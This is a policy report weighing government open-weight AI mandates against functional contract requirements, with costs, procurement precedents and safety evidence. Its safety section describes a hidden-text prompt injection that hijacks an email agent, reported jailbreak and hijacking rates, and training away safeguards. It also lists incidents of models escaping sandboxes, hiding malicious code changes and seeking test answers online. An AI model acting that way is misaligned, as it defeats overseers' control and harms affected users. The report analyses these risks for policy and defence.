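Developers of open-weight models have changed course before. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed leaders when it came out in 2024, according to Raschka. In April 2026, Meta offered its new Muse Spark model only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's records. An open-weight Muse Spark has since appeared, but it scored 56.6 on DeepSWE in Amazon's comparison, far below Ergo. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as paid services. Europe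 could also lose access to new Chinese models if China adopted the curbs it was considering in July.

Companies that earn most of their money from closed models have a reason not to release the weights of their best ones. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it launched GPT-5, a closed model. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a wider difference than the average eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Amazon has less to lose by publishing a strong model because it sells chips and rents out computers, but that could change if its own AI services became more profitable.

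### Could government demand change the market?

In the adoption model described earlier, a required technology spreads to everyone else only if its quality makes up for its smaller share of users. If governments bought 10% of AI services, an open-weight model would have to be better than its closed rivals by 0.8 times the network effect, and it is currently worse. A mandate could make a weaker technology spread only if government accounted for more than half of AI spending. No reliable figure for that share seems to exist, but more than half is implausible for any single Western government.

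Network effects between AI models are probably too weak for a mandate to sway private buyers, so it is unlikely to displace closed models. Open-weight models also do not need a mandate to spread, because private buyers already choose them often. The OpenRouter ranking shows this, though it covers only traffic through that service.

A better argument for a mandate is that steady public demand would give developers a dependable market, and so a reason to invest in better open-weight models. There is some evidence for this. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon created the model after customers asked for one, particularly an open-weight model from an American provider. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts further investment.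 If closed models are ahead mainly because they earn more, a large new customer could help open models catch up.

But Amazon's account is a company's explanation of its own product, and it describes demand that arose without any mandate. The argument also has to explain how the money reaches the developer. An agency that downloads Ergo and runs it on its own servers pays Amazon nothing for the model. Amazon earns something if the agency uses its hosted version, at $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million received. Suppose two million officials each sent 500,000 tokens and received 100,000 every working day, which is heavy use for a chat assistant but ordinary for software agents:

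($0.50 + $0.30) × 250 days × 2 million ≈ $400 million a year

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer has to replace it within months to keep up. Most of the $400 million would pay for running the computers. If the licence let other companies host the same weights, they could undercut Amazon without paying to train anything. Ada's history is not encouraging either. After more than a decade of Pentagon demand, two suppliers dominated the market for its compilers.

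Public demand might also improve models for the wrong tasks. Interconnects expects companies to adopt open models mainly for repetitive automated work, and expects this to bring investment in efficient, specialised models. Government has plenty of such work, so a mandate could well produce cheaper and better models for tasks like sorting forms, where agencies lose least from the lag today. Interconnects also thinks closed laboratories may pull further ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which open-weight developers don't get from models that run on an agency's own machines.

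A government that wants better open-weight models could pay for them directly. Switzerland did so with Apertus, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Apertus shows that a state can finance a fully open model, but not that it can finance a leading one. It is not among the seven open-weight models that Amazon chose to compare with Ergo.

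## Would an open-weight mandate leave government with less safe models?

An open-weight mandate would probably make government AI less safe at first, because agencies would lose the filters that closed suppliers run and would have to install every fix themselves. Some open-weight models are also easier to trick than the leading closed ones, though this varies widely between developers. A mandate would increase risks outside government only if it led developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed.

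### Hostile text and hijacked agents

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI *agent*, a model that can act through software tools, to sort its email. A fraudster sends in a document containing an instruction, in white text on a white page, to forward the last ten case files to an outside address. An official would not notice it, but the model reads all the text in the file and cannot reliably tell its employer's instructions from a stranger's. If the model forwards the files, the fraudster has *hijacked* the agent without breaking into any computer.

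CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, published tests of this weakness in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

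CAISI also tried a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. With it, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a risk for any assistant the public can use, since a stranger could get a city's chatbot to write a scam letter.

A 12-fold difference grows in importance when attackers can keep trying. Suppose one model obeys 1% of hostile messages and another obeys 12%. (These rates are invented; only the ratio is CAISI's.) If each message has an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is:

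1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% for the first model

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72% for the second

After 50 messages the figures would be about 40% and almost 100%. The first model would be much safer for the benefits office, but still not safe enough to send case files without a person's approval.

### What the American tests compare

The 2025 results compare DeepSeek with American developers rather than open models with closed ones, since one of the American models, gpt-oss, also has downloadable weights. DeepSeek may have put less work into security than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

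CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, support that explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private benchmark in which agents handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid attacks with four malicious goals in each kind of file. For each combination of file type and goal, they chose whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on one set of examples, then tried it on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

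CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious goal and one kind of file, so the ranking is less certain than the first result.

Publishing the weights therefore does not in itself make a model easy to hijack, but it does help a patient attacker. A fraudster who knows which model the benefits office runs can download it and try thousands of attacks at home, where no supplier will notice and close the account.

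CAISI's test setup also resembles the choice an agency would face. CAISI used the American models through their makers' services, with the companies' filters switched on, and ran the downloaded Chinese models on its own servers. An agency that moved from a closed service to a downloaded model would make the same change unless it bought or built its own filters. The tests therefore give a fair idea of what an agency without its own filters would get, though they are a poor measure of how openness itself affects a model.

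GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests less consistently than it resisted hijacking. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even when testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant, Jason Baker, who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Forum talk is weak evidence, but hackers also use jailbreaks other than the public ones CAISI tried.

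CAISI has not run the same tests on every model. It measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. That test does not compare safeguards between models, because the testers switched off the American models' filters to measure how well models could hack.

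| Results published | Open-weight model | Hijacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey hostile instructions | Answered 94% after a jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | Not tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Resisted all public attacks, but did worse than closed US models against tailored ones | Refused most, but helped to build attacks |
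| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not tested | Helped to build attacks |

### Wrong and slanted answers

In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That would matter to a foreign ministry preparing a briefing on Taiwan, but much less to a tax office. An agency could fine-tune the model to reduce the slant, as Perplexity did with its version of R1, and would then have to check whether it had worked.

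Ordinary mistakes probably affect more agencies. On Moonshot's own stress test, the rate of false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The prompts were deliberately difficult (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so everyday error rates should be lower. On those figures, an agency that stayed on K3 because it had already approved it would get nearly three times as many false claims on hard questions as one that upgraded to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published about three months later.

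Models can also ignore their users' instructions. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, did so repeatedly in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Several closed models have done the same, with worse consequences.

### Who installs the fix?

Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase makes Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, reveal the documents it is working on. If Ergo were available only as a remote service, Amazon could block the phrase that evening for every customer. With a downloaded model, the repair would go like this:

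1. Amazon trains a corrected version and publishes it. It cannot simply rewrite a faulty line.
2. Each agency finds out that the new version exists.
3. The agency downloads it, repeats any fine-tuning it did on the old one, and tests the result.
4. It gets security approval and replaces every copy.

Until an agency has finished replacing its old copy of a model, that copy remains as vulnerable as before. Amazon cannot switch it off or find out who is still running it. Amazon may also owe nothing to an agency that downloaded the model for free, and if it has moved on to other products, it may not release a fix at all.

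A new version can also come with new licence terms, which an agency has to accept if it needs that version to get a fix. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

The agency, or a contractor it pays, therefore becomes responsible for keeping the model safe. According to TechInformed, British guidance is that organisations deploying such a model should decide who owns it, monitors it and can stop it. Many agencies would probably be slow to do this work, judging by the missed IPv6 deadlines and Korea's outdated banking programs.

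An agency could avoid most of this work by paying a cloud company to host an open-weight model and keep it up to date. It would then depend on that company's diligence, much as it would with a closed supplier, but it could move the same model to another host. Running its own copy also protects an agency from updates that make the model worse.

Closed products need repairs too. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a hijacking attack that could have let an intruder control the systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. The combination would have been just as dangerous in an open-weight system, but OpenAI could repair its product centrally.

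### Training the safeguards away

Criminals can misuse an open-weight model even if it resists jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the safeguards out. CAISI notes that its jailbreak results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since it did not test versions with the safeguards removed. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer may not have worked, but a closed service would probably have refused, and its operator could have closed his account.

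Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that even without such training, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be valuable. CAISI's results for the earlier GLM-5.2 were milder.

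Z.ai did take precautions with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks to evaluate their safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also reserved sensitive features for vetted partners and published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The list helps the projects' maintainers, but the feature restrictions offer weaker protection because Z.ai can enforce them only on its own service.

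### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable defence is to keep a model from learning dangerous skills, since an attacker cannot simply unlock knowledge the model never had. Developers do this by removing certain material from the training data.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. The company had found that its models got better at attacking software as it trained them on more general coding, although it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the improvement to security material in the training text and to security tasks among the exercises used in the last stage of training. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

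According to Maier, Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model a short hint and the source code of real programs that had recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make each program run code the model chose, which usually gives an attacker control.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without removing the material | 90.5% |
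| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of what the model had gained over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

An attacker would still succeed four times out of five. Moonshot argues that the release is acceptable because K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and because defenders can use it to check old code. Outsiders cannot confirm the first claim from Moonshot's private test. The figures are still useful because few developers publish results both with and without a safety measure.

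O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, and were resistant to learning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. This resistance was more than ten times better than that of earlier methods, which add protection after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, an attacker who already had the right documents could put them in the prompt, and a filtered model could still use the dangerous information in them.

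These results probably differ for two reasons. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is a fairly separate body of facts, while finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data from the beginning of training, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training the existing K3 further. The filtering therefore could not undo what K3 had already learned. The method may also work less well at K3's scale, since K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and the biology models had 6.9 billion.

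### Would a mandate put more dangerous models in circulation?

An agency that downloads a model already on the internet doesn't make that model easier for criminals to get. The mandate adds danger outside government only if it leads developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept private or released later. How much danger it adds depends on how much stronger those models are than the ones attackers can already download.

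If an American company released an open-weight model no better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro to win government contracts, attackers would gain little. Releasing one as good as the best closed models would give them that ability several months earlier. UK AISI measured closed models' lead in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Software companies use that time to find and repair flaws before the ability to exploit them becomes freely available. For example, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and no developer could restrict access in this way after publishing a model's weights.

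Government demand is probably too small to persuade the leading closed laboratories to publish their best models, so one country's mandate would likely add only modest risk. The risk would be greater if many governments adopted the same rule, or if a state paid for a leading open-weight model itself. UK AISI has called the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A government that regretted encouraging a release could stop paying, but copies of the model would stay in circulation.

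### Closed models break out too

The companies that signed Microsoft's letter supporting open weights argued that closed models are not necessarily safe, and events in 2026 support that argument. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists several cases in which closed models did things their testers had not intended, along with one involving an open model.

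| Model | Weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | Closed | Escaped a hacking test and breached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Closed | An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then tried to cover its tracks |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Reached the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems |
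| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Open | Escaped a test environment, but did not break into anyone else's systems |

Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox through a configuration flaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that the model searched online for the answers to its test.

The closed models did more damage, but four incidents are too few to establish which type is more dangerous. The closed models were generally more capable, and their developers may test them more heavily, which creates more opportunities for an escape. All the models seem to have had the same basic fault of pursuing a task beyond the limits their testers had set. Keeping the weights private does not fix that fault, but it lets the developer restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. Users of a downloaded model would each have to do so themselves.

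For a government agency, the risk from an AI agent depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that can reach the open internet or change other systems is a risk whoever made it. Under an open-weight mandate, the agency's own staff would have to build the barriers that contain the agent and watch for escapes, and even specialist testing companies have made mistakes doing this.

### The exemption from White House testing

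In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI, and the White House then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on August 5 in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the reviews would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not cover open-weight models. They cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, which the White House had not published.

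MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, believes that the exemption from safety checks covers both American and Chinese open models. He attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting them from safety checks, which is a separate issue.

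MacCarthy mainly argues that the risks of ordinary use are the same whether or not a developer publishes the weights. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no sense in rigorously testing the first model and exempting the second because anyone can download it.

Opponents of testing open models say it would be pointless because a criminal can remove the safeguards within minutes and then use a different model from the one the government approved. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their answers. This is his weakest point, because a company can refuse to fine-tune its closed model for a suspicious customer and limit how many answers that customer collects, but a developer has no such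 control over published weights.

A better reply is that most users never remove the safeguards. A benefits office would run the model largely as published, so a test of that version would be directly relevant. To learn the worst that criminals could do with the model, the government could test it with its safeguards removed.

The second objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. A review has little force unless the government can block a model that fails, and the AI reporter Tony Peng argues that a ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and US law can reach both. A ban would not remove every copy, but it would make a dangerous model much less convenient to use. For sites and companies abroad, he proposes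 cooperation with China, and he thinks that requiring every model to pass the same tests before it enters the American market would give Washington something to bargain with. Peng is probably right that a ban would not stop skilled hackers backed by a foreign state, but it would probably hinder ordinary criminals, as MacCarthy expects.

Neither objection addresses the timing of the tests. A company can still withdraw a closed model if a reviewer finds a serious fault a month after launch, but it can only act on a fault in an open-weight model before publishing the weights, so early testing is more valuable for open models. Early testing is also practical. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment on July 23. But CAISI didn't publish its results for GLM-5.3 until September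 17, about three weeks after the weights were released.

### A mandate while the exemption stands

If the US government imposed a strict open-weight mandate now, its agencies would have to use the one group of models that its own framework for reviewing new AI leaves out. An agency using a reviewed closed model would have to replace it with an unreviewed open-weight one.

CAISI does test some open models after their release, but mostly Chinese ones. In early December, the newest model on NIST's published list (where the centre is now named CAISSI) was GLM-5.3. The list did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro or the newly released Ergo, which American agencies would be most likely to choose if the government also banned Chinese models. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government buys for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. An agency that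 downloaded Ergo for free and ran it on its own servers might never go through that process.

Each agency would then have to do its own testing or rely on the developer's word. The harm from a hijacked model would depend on its work. An assistant that can only answer tax questions from public documents might give a taxpayer a wrong answer. The benefits office's email agent can open case files and send messages, so one hidden line of text could cause a data breach.

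## Which form of rule would best avoid the known failures?

A functional requirement would probably avoid more of the known failures than an open-weight mandate in either form. An agency could use whichever model suited its work, and its contract would protect it if the supplier changed or withdrew the model. The requirement works only if auditors can check the contract terms, because a supplier can satisfy vague terms without changing anything.

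| Form of rule | Failure it risks | Failure it avoids | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict open-weight mandate | Ada and GOSIP, where staff worked around a product that suited them badly | Massachusetts, where agencies complied and kept the same supplier | Sellers of closed models, cyber defence and intelligence agencies |
| Default mandate with waivers | Ada, where managers were afraid to ask for waivers | Massachusetts, where the rule threatened the tools blind staff relied on | Sellers of closed models, agencies that dislike the paperwork |
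| Functional requirement | Massachusetts, where the supplier met the terms and kept its customers | Ada and GOSIP, where the government backed a technology the market rejected | Suppliers that refuse inspection, contractors that resell other companies' models |

The best argument for a strict mandate is that an agency would have to give up its closed supplier to comply, and could not just convert a few files, as Massachusetts officials could. But because open-weight models lag closed ones in capability, cyber defence teams would have good reason to evade the rule, as Pentagon projects evaded the Ada mandate by writing C without approval. And if most agencies settled on one or two models, a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened with Korea's banking programs.

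A default mandate would need better waivers than the Ada mandate had. Each waiver could have an end date and an exit plan, like Schleswig-Holstein's OneNote licences, and could be based on a test using the agency's own files. Sellers of closed models would still object, but less strongly because they could win contracts through waivers.

### Four terms a closed supplier could meet

A functional requirement could include four terms, which differ a good deal in cost and in how hard suppliers would resist them.

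The most demanding option is inspection of the weights in a secure room. The supplier would load the model onto a machine with no internet connection. Auditors would run their own tests, examine the model's internal activity and leave with their results but not the weights. They would then need to confirm that the agency was using the same model. Britain had this problem with Huawei. Security-cleared staff examined the company's network code at a special centre, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that they still could not confirm that British networks were running the same code. With an AI model, auditors could compare digital fingerprints of the two files, but only if they had access to the machine running the agency's copy.

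The General Services Administration (GSA) settled for an easier requirement in its 2026 contract clause. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Will adds that the government may suspend use of a model at any time. The tests are black-box, but they cover the version that staff actually use.

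Another term would keep the model version unchanged for a set period. Under the GSA clause, a contractor that replaces a model must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency run the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company makes the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. These periods are short for a government, since the Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude.

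Suppliers' normal practice is not much more generous. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. That version's name includes the date September 29, 2025, so it lasted about 14 months. A rule requiring two years would have excluded it unless Anthropic had made a special arrangement. The rule would also have to let suppliers install security fixes during the fixed period. Otherwise, agencies would have to choose between an approved product and a repaired one, as they did under FIPS 140.

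Under an *escrow* agreement, the supplier would deposit the weights with a third party, which would release them to the agency if the supplier went bankrupt or withdrew the model. The agency would also need suitable computers, the software that runs the model and a licence to use both the model and the software. Someone would have to run the stored copy periodically to check that it worked. As a precedent, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to consider escrow for the technical data and software it needs to maintain weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

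Escrow would not have helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because the company offered to keep supplying Claude and the government ordered Claude's removal. Developers would probably resist escrow more than any other term, since it gives thieves another place to steal the model from. An agency that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company gets similar protection without escrow, because it can move to another host.

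A requirement to export the agency's data, instructions, logs and test questions is the cheapest and least controversial term. But the agency has to ask in time, because the GSA clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights", when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential records, but it could also destroy a customised model that the agency had forgotten to copy.

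### Recommended terms and binding ones

Washington has recommended terms like these for some time. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to consider data portability and interoperability to avoid costly dependence on a supplier. According to JD Supra, the memorandum recommends that tenders cover the portability of both data and models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the intelligence agencies must develop model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information. Congress did not require the agencies to use those terms.

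The closest binding precedent is a weapons law in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Pentagon to design major weapon programmes with a *modular open system approach* "to the maximum extent practicable". A modular aircraft has separate components that connect through documented interfaces, so the Pentagon can buy a better optical sensor from another company without redesigning the plane. The interfaces must either follow a widely supported standard or come with a machine-readable description of the data that passes through them. The law applies to major programmes that passed an early approval point after January 1, 2019, and Congress extended it to other programmes in 2021. Like a functional AI requirement, it would not dictate which product to buy.

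GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) reviewed 20 programmes, of which 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent. Others cited the extra cost and time of the design work. None of the 20 had formally compared costs with benefits, because Pentagon policy did not explicitly require it. GAO warned that officials focused on buying quickly and cheaply may overlook later savings, even though operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost.

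The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" probably made it easier for managers to opt out. The Pentagon had encouraged open standards in weapon electronics for about two decades before Congress passed the law, but persuasion alone had not been enough. An AI rule would do better with requirements that an auditor can check with a yes or no, such as whether the supplier kept the same version available for 12 months.

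GAO also explains that managing hundreds or thousands of interfaces would be costly and impractical, so a programme needs open standards only where parts are likely to change or fail, or have to work with other systems. In a government AI system, the model is the part most likely to change. If a benefits office's software sends its requests in a format that several suppliers accept, the office can replace the model and keep the rest. But programme officials told GAO that open interfaces may help adversaries find weaknesses.

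A bill on military AI would apply the same idea to models. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 1775, comes from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican. It would do the following:

- The Pentagon would have to hold a competition each time it bought cloud computing, data infrastructure or a *foundation model*, broadly a general-purpose model with at least a billion parameters.
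- The government would keep exclusive rights to access and use its own data. Suppliers with large defence contracts could not train commercial products on that data without the Pentagon's permission.
- The competitions would have to give priority to security, auditability and systems that work together, and include modular open systems.
- Officials could exempt a contract from the rules on data use if they judged this necessary for national security. An annual public report would list the date and purpose of each exemption.

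Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) argues that the Pentagon must avoid terms that make switching suppliers difficult or expensive. Closed and open models could both compete under S. 1775. But the bill does not define auditability or require a fixed model version or escrow, so a supplier could probably win a contract with an ordinary remote service. PolicySoup's *S. 1775 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

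GSA's experience shows that contractors would fight a functional requirement. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, joined others in objecting to the June draft's duties for open-weight developers and asked for a phased start (PSC 2026). Some companies warned that they might look for government contracts outside GSA. Another contractors' coalition, quoted by Will, said that companies generally could not provide the detailed records of a model's intermediate steps that GSA wanted. In the final clause, GSA asks for those records only as far as the system already produces them. Even GSA, a very large buyer, had to accept "reasonable efforts" on successor models, so a small country or a city would probably get less.

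### Clauses worth adding to any form of rule

A safety test should cover both open and closed models, and should assess each system as the agency will run it, with its filters and permissions in place. The fiscal 2026 defence act provides a starting point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Pentagon must set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements.

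Required testing could create a queue like the one for encryption products. To reduce that risk, the rule could set a deadline for the testers and require the longest tests only for systems that can do serious harm, such as agents that act without a clerk's approval. Agencies could also share results. When GSA made Meta's Llama models available across the government, it checked once, for every agency, that they met federal requirements. That made an open-weight model easier to adopt without requiring any agency to use it.

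Published waiver data would show where the required technology falls short. If 40 agencies obtained waivers because open-weight models failed at searching long case files, developers would know what to improve and legislators would know what burden the rule imposed. S. 1775 calls only for the date and purpose of each exemption. A useful record would add the task, the test scores and the expiry date. It would also need a survey of the models agencies actually use, since the Pentagon granted few Ada waivers even though use of other languages was widespread.

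A review date matters more for AI than it did for document formats, because a rule written around today's models could be out of date within a year. Korea kept its certificate rule for more than a decade, partly because nothing forced the government to reconsider it. But if suppliers know the rule may lapse in two years, some will wait instead of adapting. The review could therefore change the terms for new purchases only, so that an agency that had bought servers to comply could keep using them.

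Every form of rule needs money. An open-weight mandate would need it mostly for engineers and computers, and a functional requirement mostly for auditors and lawyers. Legislators tend to leave out this funding. The military departments are legally required to make resources and expertise available for modular systems, yet GAO found that they had not even assessed what they needed.

### Ten million letters a year

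Suppose an agency receives 10 million letters a year and uses a model to draft the replies. For each letter, the model reads 4,000 tokens (the letter, the agency's instructions and the relevant rules) and writes 1,000. In a year, it reads 40 billion tokens and writes 10 billion, for a total of 50 billion.

At Amazon's prices for hosted Ergo, $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, the yearly bill would be:

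40,000 × $1 + 10,000 × $3 = $70,000

Prices for closed models vary widely. If the one the agency preferred cost $5 and $25 per million, the bill would be:

40,000 × $5 + 10,000 × $25 = $450,000

If the agency ran Ergo itself, it would need its own servers. If a server large enough for the model, with eight powerful graphics processors, costs $400,000 and lasts four years, buying two in case one fails would cost $200,000 a year. Electricity would add about $26,000 a year if each server draws 10 kilowatts around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The workload averages fewer than 1,600 tokens a second, which one such server could probably handle.

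An engineer costs perhaps $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads. Every option needs one engineer to connect the model to the letter system and test new versions. Running the servers, installing fixes and watching for attacks would take at least two more.

| Yearly cost | Closed service | Ergo, hosted by Amazon | Ergo on the agency's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $450,000 | $70,000 | None |
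| Servers and electricity | None | None | $226,000 |
| Staff | $200,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $650,000 | $270,000 | $826,000 |
| Per letter | 6.5 cents | 2.7 cents | 8.3 cents |

Only Ergo's token prices are published figures, and the rest are rounded assumptions. Staff make up most of the cost of self-hosting. With one extra engineer instead of two, the total falls to $626,000, slightly below the closed service. If five agencies of this size shared the two servers and two extra engineers, each would pay about $125,000, far less than the closed service's $450,000 but still more than Amazon's $70,000.

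Mistakes could easily matter more than any of these prices. Hosted Ergo is $380,000 a year cheaper than the closed service, but if each bad draft costs $5 of a clerk's time, 76,000 more bad drafts a year would cancel that saving. That is fewer than one for every hundred letters, and the agency would have to test both models on several thousand old letters to detect a difference that small.

A strict mandate would make the agency use an open-weight model whatever the test showed. If the rule let the agency rent Ergo from Amazon, it would save money as long as Ergo's drafts were nearly as good. If the rule required government computers, the agency's costs would be roughly triple those of renting. If Ergo produced two more bad drafts per hundred letters, the agency would spend an extra $1 million a year correcting them and could do nothing about it.

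Under a default mandate, the agency would start with Ergo and run the comparison. It would apply for a waiver only if the closed model's better drafts were worth more than $380,000. Applying would be a small burden if the waiver office accepted the test results and answered within weeks. If the application had to go to a minister's deputy and took six months, the agency would probably keep Ergo and put up with the mistakes.

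Under a functional requirement, the agency would invite bids from anyone who could keep a version fixed for a year, let officials test it and export the data and instructions. It would not need a secure room or escrow, because clerks check every draft and a supplier's failure would only delay letters. Amazon could bid with Ergo, and a closed developer could bid with its own model. At these prices, Ergo would win unless its drafts were noticeably worse. The agency would probably end up with the same model that a strict mandate would have imposed, but it could choose a different one at the next tender.
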